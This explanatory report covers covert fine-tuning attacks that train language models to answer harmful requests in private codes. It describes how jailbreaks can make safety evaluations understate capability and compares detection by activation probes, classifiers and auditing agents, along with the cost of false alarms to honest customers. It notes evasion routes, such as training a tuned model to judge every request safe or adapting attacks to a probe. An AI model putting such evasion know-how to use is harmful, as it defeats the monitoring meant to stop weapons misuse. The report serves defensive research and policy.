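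If every company relies on this comparison, each could also cite the others' models as a reason not to improve its own safeguards, and the overall risk would stay high. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that a company's systems matter less given the unavoidable risks from other AI systems. The policy allows Anthropic to use this argument, but Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

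OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a stricter baseline. Its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, before today's open-weight models existed. A model can therefore cross the threshold even if a free model is just as helpful.

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under these rules, a provider couldn't dismiss a covert fine-tuning attack merely by showing that an open model is as capable as the attacked one.

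### Safety tests that understate what a model can do

Capability loss can also mislead the people who test models for danger. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 70 or more on a test of dangerous knowledge. A new model would score 80 if it answered, but it refuses. An evaluator gets past the refusals with a jailbreak that lowers the model's accuracy by a quarter, so it scores 60. The evaluator wrongly concludes that the model doesn't need the stronger safeguards.

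An evaluator who knew the loss was 25% could correct a score of 60 to 60 / (1 − 0.25) = 80. Usually the evaluator has only an estimate from harmless questions, so leaving a margin is more cautious. If the method could lower scores by up to 25%, any model that scores 52.5 or more (70 × 0.75) might have scored at least 70, the threshold, without the loss.

Anthropic had a non-numerical margin of this kind in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it has since replaced. A model could keep the lower of two levels of safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds.

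It is better to test a model's capability without using a method that reduces it. OpenAI says it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, using the most capable settings and the best supporting software available. A developer can do this, but outside researchers often have only the public model and must rely on jailbreaks, so their results are more likely to underestimate the model's capability.

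A test score can understate what a model can do, even if the model never refuses. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes research that measured the length of hacking tasks a model can complete by the time a person would need. For GPT-5.3 Codex, that length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when researchers let the model use ten million tokens instead of two million. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, partly because methods for getting the most out of models keep improving.

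A provider that tries a covert fine-tuning attack on its own model may find that the model performs badly when it uses the encoding. The encoding may really reduce the model's capability that much, or the testers may not have practised enough or given the model enough time to think. A determined attacker could do better, so one poor result is weak evidence that the attack is harmless.

Under OpenAI's framework, letting customers fine-tune an existing model can require a new assessment of its capabilities or safeguards. But if the base model is below the "High" threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safeguards for the tuned model unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

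This exemption is reasonable for covert fine-tuning attacks if OpenAI tested the base model without its refusals. The attack removes refusals and usually lowers capability, so it shouldn't turn a model that was harmless without refusals into a dangerous one. This reasoning doesn't apply to a base model above the threshold, because its safety depends on the refusals and monitoring that the attack is designed to get around.

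According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the 2025 framework update overall but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August.

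## What fine-tuning providers can detect, and what detection costs honest customers

A provider can look for signs of a covert fine-tuning attack in the uploaded data, the finished model or the requests people send to that model, so the provider doesn't have to rely on attackers getting poor answers. Every method is sometimes wrong, and after a false alarm the provider rejects an honest customer's training job or blocks their request.

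### The CIFR benchmark

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduced the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) to measure both missed attacks and false alarms. The benchmark uses separate copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, some fine-tuned as an honest customer might do it and others as an attacker might.

The honest copies were trained for three common uses: general chat, answering questions about proteins, and distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers to gain some of its ability at a lower running cost. Each attacked copy learned to answer harmful requests in one of seven codes, some of them ciphers and others steganographic.

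The monitor was trained on only four of the seven codes, because it could have done well by memorising codes it had seen. Of the other three, two resembled codes used in training and the third worked on a different principle. The harmful requests in the test were also new to the monitor.

On honest customers' copies of the model, a monitor has to let through ordinary requests, such as a question about what an enzyme does, and catch harmful requests in plaintext. Harmful requests are a concern even here because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals.

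### Four monitors

The study compared four ways of monitoring a tuned model. The simplest was OpenAI's moderation filter, a small model that scores text for categories of harm such as violence. The second was a separate frontier model, a version of Claude Sonnet from October 2024, instructed to look for encoded messages. The third was the tuned model itself, asked to judge whether each request was safe. The fourth was an activation probe, which uses the tuned model's internal activations to estimate whether a request is harmful.

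| Monitor | Accuracy on encoded harmful requests | Accuracy on honest copies |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation filter | 0–0.2% | 66–99.8% |
| Separate frontier model | 46–100% | 83–99.7% |
| Tuned model judging itself | 87–99.9% | 86–99.9% |
| Activation probe | 97–100% | 99.6–100% |

Each range runs from a monitor's worst result to its best across the codes or honest copies. The last column seems to combine harmless requests with harmful ones in plaintext, so it isn't a false positive rate. A monitor could score badly there by blocking harmless requests or by missing harmful ones.

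The moderation filter failed because it cannot read a private code. The frontier model did much better on some codes, but it was instructed to reject anything doubtful. It may often have flagged requests only because the text looked strange, in which case it would also flag an honest customer's strange but harmless data.

The tuned model has an advantage because it can decode the requests. But the attacker chose its training data, and could have trained it to label every request safe. The tested attack didn't include such training, so the range of 87% to 99.9% is probably optimistic.

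The probe was the most accurate monitor overall. The paper's abstract gives its accuracy as over 99%, which is the average over the seven codes. On the three codes it wasn't trained on, its accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 99.5%.

### How the probe works

As a language model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. The probe uses the list for the request's last token, taken from layer 32 of the model's 80. Each token's numbers can draw on all the tokens before it, so the last token's list can contain information about the whole request. If h is this list, then

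score = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The expression w · h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until harmful requests score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0.

Suppose h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The real h has 8,192 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

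The provider then chooses thresholds. It might block any request that scores above 0.9 and send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a second check. Lower thresholds catch more harmful requests but also flag more harmless ones.

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a probe trained on one customer's model might not work on another's. A single probe was therefore trained on activations from many tuned copies, both benign and attacked, which encourages it to rely on features that all the copies share. A provider could then use the probe, without retraining it, on a new customer's model.

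A probe trained only on plaintext requests did poorly on unfamiliar codes. Adding one family of codes to its training data improved it greatly, and each further family improved it slightly. The choice of layer mattered much less, since most of the middle layers worked about equally well and accuracy fell only near the beginning and end of the model.

A probe can work on a code that nobody at the company can read, perhaps because it uses the meaning that the model has to work out to give a useful answer. Tian and colleagues found that models tuned on harmful plaintext still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. If the same is true for encoded requests, an attacker can't easily escape the probe by choosing a code that the model can barely use, because the answers would be poor too. CIFR doesn't test this idea, because it excludes the codes that the model couldn't use.

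### Detecting harm or detecting codes

The probe may have scored well by detecting encoded text rather than harm. CIFR deliberately does not define harmless use of an attacked model, so every encoded request in it is harmful. A probe that flagged all encoded text would therefore have scored 100% on those requests. It could also have done well on the honest copies, as long as it recognised harmful requests in plaintext. The probe's sharp improvement after training on one family of codes fits both explanations equally well.

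Another experiment is open to both explanations. After training a probe, the researchers removed the information it had used from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. They did this 500 times. The first 100 probes were almost perfectly accurate, and accuracy stayed above chance until about the 300th. They concluded that information about harm is spread widely through the activations, so any single probe could miss some of it. But encoded and ordinary text differ in many ways besides harm, and those differences could also produce a long series of accurate probes.

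There is some evidence that the probes detect harm. When their creators pushed the model's activations along the probes' directions, the model sometimes answered a plaintext question about hacking that it would otherwise refuse. The same push did not meaningfully change its answer to a harmless question about cybersecurity. This suggests that at least some of the directions relate to harm or refusal, though the published examples cover only a few requests.

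Researchers could help separate the two explanations by sending the attacked models harmless requests in the same codes, such as an encoded request for a soup recipe. If the probe flagged these requests, it would be detecting the codes.

The results show that a probe can catch encoded requests that other monitors miss, but the benchmark doesn't include adaptive attackers, who know about the probe and try to train the model to defeat it. The benchmark also covers only seven codes and one model, released in 2024.

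### Monitoring every request with Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues designed Constitutional Classifiers++ to protect Claude models from people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also uses an activation probe, but unlike the CIFR probe, this one combines activations from all the layers and updates its score as the model writes, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

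A single odd word could cause a false alarm, so the system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens. During training, it gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, so the probe can score a conversation as harmless until the harmful part begins. Both techniques reduced the number of successful attacks in tests.

The probe adds almost no computation, because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

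When the probe gives a high score, the system sends the conversation to a second classifier instead of blocking the request immediately. This classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. On a set of past jailbreak attempts, the probe and a separate classifier made more independent mistakes than two separate classifiers did, so each could correct some of the other's errors.

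Anthropic tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests. An earlier version of Constitutional Classifiers had refused 0.38%. Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new system and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

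These results don't carry over directly to a covert fine-tuning attack. The testers couldn't change the model's weights, whereas a fine-tuning customer can, which changes the activations that the probe depends on. The second classifier would also be less effective. Seeing the request next to the answer helps when the request explains how to read the answer, as in many jailbreaks. In a covert fine-tuning attack, the model learned the code during fine-tuning, so the conversation may not explain it.

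### Why most flags can be false

Even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose customers send one million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. A monitor that flags 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones will flag 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags will be correct.

In general, if a share q of requests is harmful,

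share of flags that are correct = (TPR × q) / (TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The next table keeps the true positive rate at 99% and varies the other two numbers.

| Harmful requests per million | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 990 | 500 | 66% |
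| 10 | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 10 | 500 | 2% |

The lower false positive rate matches the share of all requests that Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged on real traffic. A provider that raises its threshold to reduce false alarms will usually miss more harmful requests too, so the 66% is optimistic. If only ten requests in a million are harmful, nearly all flags are false at either rate.

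A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose it confirms 95% of the 990 correct flags in the first example and only 2% of the 9,990 false ones. That leaves about 940 correct flags and 200 false ones, so 82% of the remaining flags are correct. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

Providers could also count flags by customer and investigate only customers with many. If a provider flags 1% of harmless requests and 99% of harmful ones, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests will get about ten flags, while an attacker who sends 1,000 harmful requests will get about 990.

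But this assumes that false alarms are spread evenly. If the monitor wrongly flags one kind of harmless text as encoded, ten customers who each send 1,000 requests of that kind could receive almost all of the 9,990 false flags. The overall rate would still be 1%, but the service would be useless to those ten. Cunningham and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. A provider should therefore measure false positives separately for each kind of customer.

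### Auditing a model before release

Providers can also look for an attack before the customer uses the model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 as an auditor in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. The auditor could read the training data, send requests to both the original and the fine-tuned model, run safety tests and write short programs. It then gave the training job a risk score from 0 to 10.

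An auditor with access to the training data can catch encoded attacks that other monitors miss. In one case, the auditor worked out a cipher from three training examples and used it to send a harmful request to the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original model could not interpret the request, but the fine-tuned model complied, and the auditor decoded its answer.

Egler and colleagues tested eight attacks, two of which used codes, and five honest fine-tunes. They trained all the models through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the attacks got past the API's existing checks. The tuned models looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful requests in plaintext. The harm appeared only when the researchers asked in the way each attack required, such as in encoded text.

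With all its tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Only 100 of the audits were of harmlessly tuned models, so that rate corresponds to a single false alarm, and allowing none cut detection to 6.2%. A smaller set of tools detected 45.3% of the attacks with no false alarms. Some of the false alarms were partly justified, because harmless tuning had weakened some models' refusals.

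A provider handles far fewer training jobs than requests, so it can spend more on checking each job. Suppose it runs 10,000 jobs, ten of which are malicious. At the detection and false-positive rates Egler and colleagues report, the auditor would flag about six of the malicious jobs and 100 honest ones. A small team could review those roughly 106 jobs by hand, but about four malicious models would still reach their owners.

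Two methods from 2026 look for what a model learned instead of trying to decode its training data. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model report the behaviour it has picked up. In tests on nine models subjected to covert fine-tuning attacks, the add-on revealed the hidden behaviour in 57.8% of attempts on average, and at least once for seven of the models. The reports described the effect of the training but never mentioned the encoding.

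*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) instead searches for text that approximates the effect of training on a dataset. On encoded harmful data, the search produced recognisably harmful instructions. Neither method requires the provider to break the code, so both could help an auditor that fails to break it.

### Honest data that looks like a code

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, such as "MKTAYIAKQR", with one letter for each building block. Someone who doesn't know the convention could easily mistake the string for a cipher. The CIFR probe scored 100% on one protein test and 99.9% on another, but its training data included proteins, so these results don't show how it would perform on other unusual notation, such as chess moves or knitting patterns.

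Egler and colleagues included protein data in their honest fine-tunes too, along with Kashmiri, a language models see little of in training. A company that wants a better chatbot for Kashmiri speakers has to teach the model to read and write text it handles badly. An attacker teaching a private code does much the same, so a detector has to distinguish the two.

Safety researchers can also trigger false alarms. In a 2026 course project on restricted reasoning, researchers wanted to train a model to reason in emojis, to see when models develop reasoning that people can't follow. OpenAI flagged their fine-tuning requests for safety reasons, so they lost access to a stronger model and used a small open-weight one instead. It mostly learned to repeat the emojis from the example in its prompt. The flag wasn't unreasonable, because a request to teach a model to reason in strange symbols resembles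 the first step of an attack.

Customers have also complained about rejections of more ordinary data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer wrote that OpenAI had rejected clean data as unsafe without explaining why. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a new model failed the safety tests even though it was trained with the same settings on a dataset that had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had made an update to stop this happening again. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the first customer's data, and the threads don't show how common such cases are.

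A false alarm does less harm if the provider explains it clearly, because the customer can then fix or defend the data. OpenAI tells customers which categories a fine-tuned model failed, and Microsoft's policy is not to charge for a job that fails because of harmful training data. But a provider that explains exactly what triggered a detector helps attackers avoid it. Human review of appeals would let the provider help honest customers without publishing those details.

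### Whether small models are safer to offer

A provider might think it safe to let anyone fine-tune small models, because they lose more capability when they work in encoded text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* gives this some support. It used models with 14 and 31 billion parameters because encoded fine-tuning attacks need "somewhat more capable models".

But 14 billion parameters is still small, and *Trojan-Speak* reported losses under 5% in models of that size. Parameter count is also a poor guide to ability, because newer small models often outperform older large ones.

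A better reason to offer small models for fine-tuning is that free models may match them even when the small models work in plaintext, so an attacker would gain little. This reason holds even if attackers find better ways to train a model in a code. But it depends on the small model being too weak to help with serious harm, which the provider can test directly on a version that doesn't refuse.

Restricting customers to small models would affect a laboratory that needs expert reasoning about proteins much more than a shop that wants short, polite answers about refunds. The shop may need nothing larger, and customers who use distillation are often trying to produce a small, cheap model anyway.

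### A private code as a warning sign

If a model learns during fine-tuning to use a code that it couldn't use before, that change is a warning sign. To test for it, a provider could encode 100 harmless four-option questions using the pattern in the customer's data and give them to the model before and after tuning. A rise in the score from 26%, about what guessing would produce, to 78%, for example, would show that the model had learned the code.

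An attacker wants the model to lose as little capability as possible when it uses the code, because that makes the attack more dangerous. But a model that uses the code well also shows a larger improvement over the original model, so this test detects the attack more easily if the provider can work out the code.

The test can't start until someone has noticed the pattern, and a steganographic code may look like ordinary writing. Strong models can also read many well-known codes without fine-tuning, so the model's score for reading the code might rise only from 75% to 80%. In that case, the provider would instead need to check whether the model's refusals had changed.

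Teaching a model a new code doesn't prove bad intent. The Kashmiri chatbot would show a similar improvement, and so would a model that had learned a factory's part numbers. These customers can explain what their data means, and an outsider can often check the explanation. It's harder to think of a business reason to teach a model to hold whole conversations in scrambled English.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that teaching a model a cipher from harmless examples can slightly increase how often it answers harmful requests in that cipher. A provider that finds a new code should therefore repeat its refusal tests in that code, even if the training examples are harmless.

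### What providers offer and check

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. On 2 July 2026, it withdrew the service from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 14 January 2027, eight days after it stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs from any customer, it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both, including customers' tuned versions. A version of one of these models tuned just before the deadline could therefore be usable for only about eight days.

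According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if monitoring suggests abuse once a model is in use, OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, or block the person responsible. It may also restrict people whose activity in biology or chemistry looks suspicious. These measures depend on detecting the activity, so they help against a covert fine-tuning attack only if some part of the monitoring works on encoded text.

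Tessl, a software company, wrote on its blog after OpenAI's announcement in May that business customers could still tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. This information is second-hand, so customers may want to confirm it with Google and Amazon.

Anthropic's terms for Bedrock require customers to follow its usage policy and cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. A provider that receives a suspicious training file could use a rule like this to ask the customer what the data means.

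Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service lets customers fine-tune open-weight models ranging from small ones to a version of Qwen with 235 billion parameters, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). Customers may download the weights of some of the models they tune, under the company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026). The company reserves the right to monitor customers' data and use, by automated or manual review, but doesn't promise to. It can suspend anyone who breaks its rules.

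In the same terms, Thinking Machines Lab promises not to use customers' data to develop or improve its technology. This protects honest customers' privacy, but it may also prevent the company from training a better monitor on real fine-tuning data.

Thinking Machines Lab has separate rules for its own models. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans attempts to remove a model's safety measures in order to produce prohibited content. Its *Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* bars users of that tier from fine-tuning the company's models or downloading their weights. A written ban won't stop a determined attacker, but it gives the company grounds to close an account.

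Monitoring matters less for open-weight models like these. Providers have the most reason to invest in probes and audits when their closed models remain more capable than open-weight ones even after the loss from working in encoded text.

### When to limit fine-tuning to vetted customers

The case for vetting customers depends on how much harm a missed attack could do. Suppose an auditor misses four malicious models out of ten. The provider may reasonably accept that to keep its service open if each model can write slightly better scam messages, but four is far too many if each could help someone make a biological weapon. A sensible rule is to let anyone fine-tune models that wouldn't be dangerous without their refusals, and to vet customers who want to fine-tune the others.

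Vetting could mean confirming a customer's identity, asking what the model is for and checking that the data fits that purpose. OpenAI's current restrictions instead select customers by whether they have used the service before, so a criminal with an active account could stay while a new hospital customer could not join.

Vetting may be harder for students and small charities than for large companies, which can produce documents and wait for approval. The provider also still needs to monitor the models that vetted customers tune, because criminals can steal a vetted customer's account and an employee of an approved company can misuse the company's account.

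For some honest customers, however, vetting would be better than an automatic filter. A protein laboratory can't explain its strings of letters to a filter. A reviewer who knows the laboratory and its work can approve the data once and tell the monitoring team to expect more of it.
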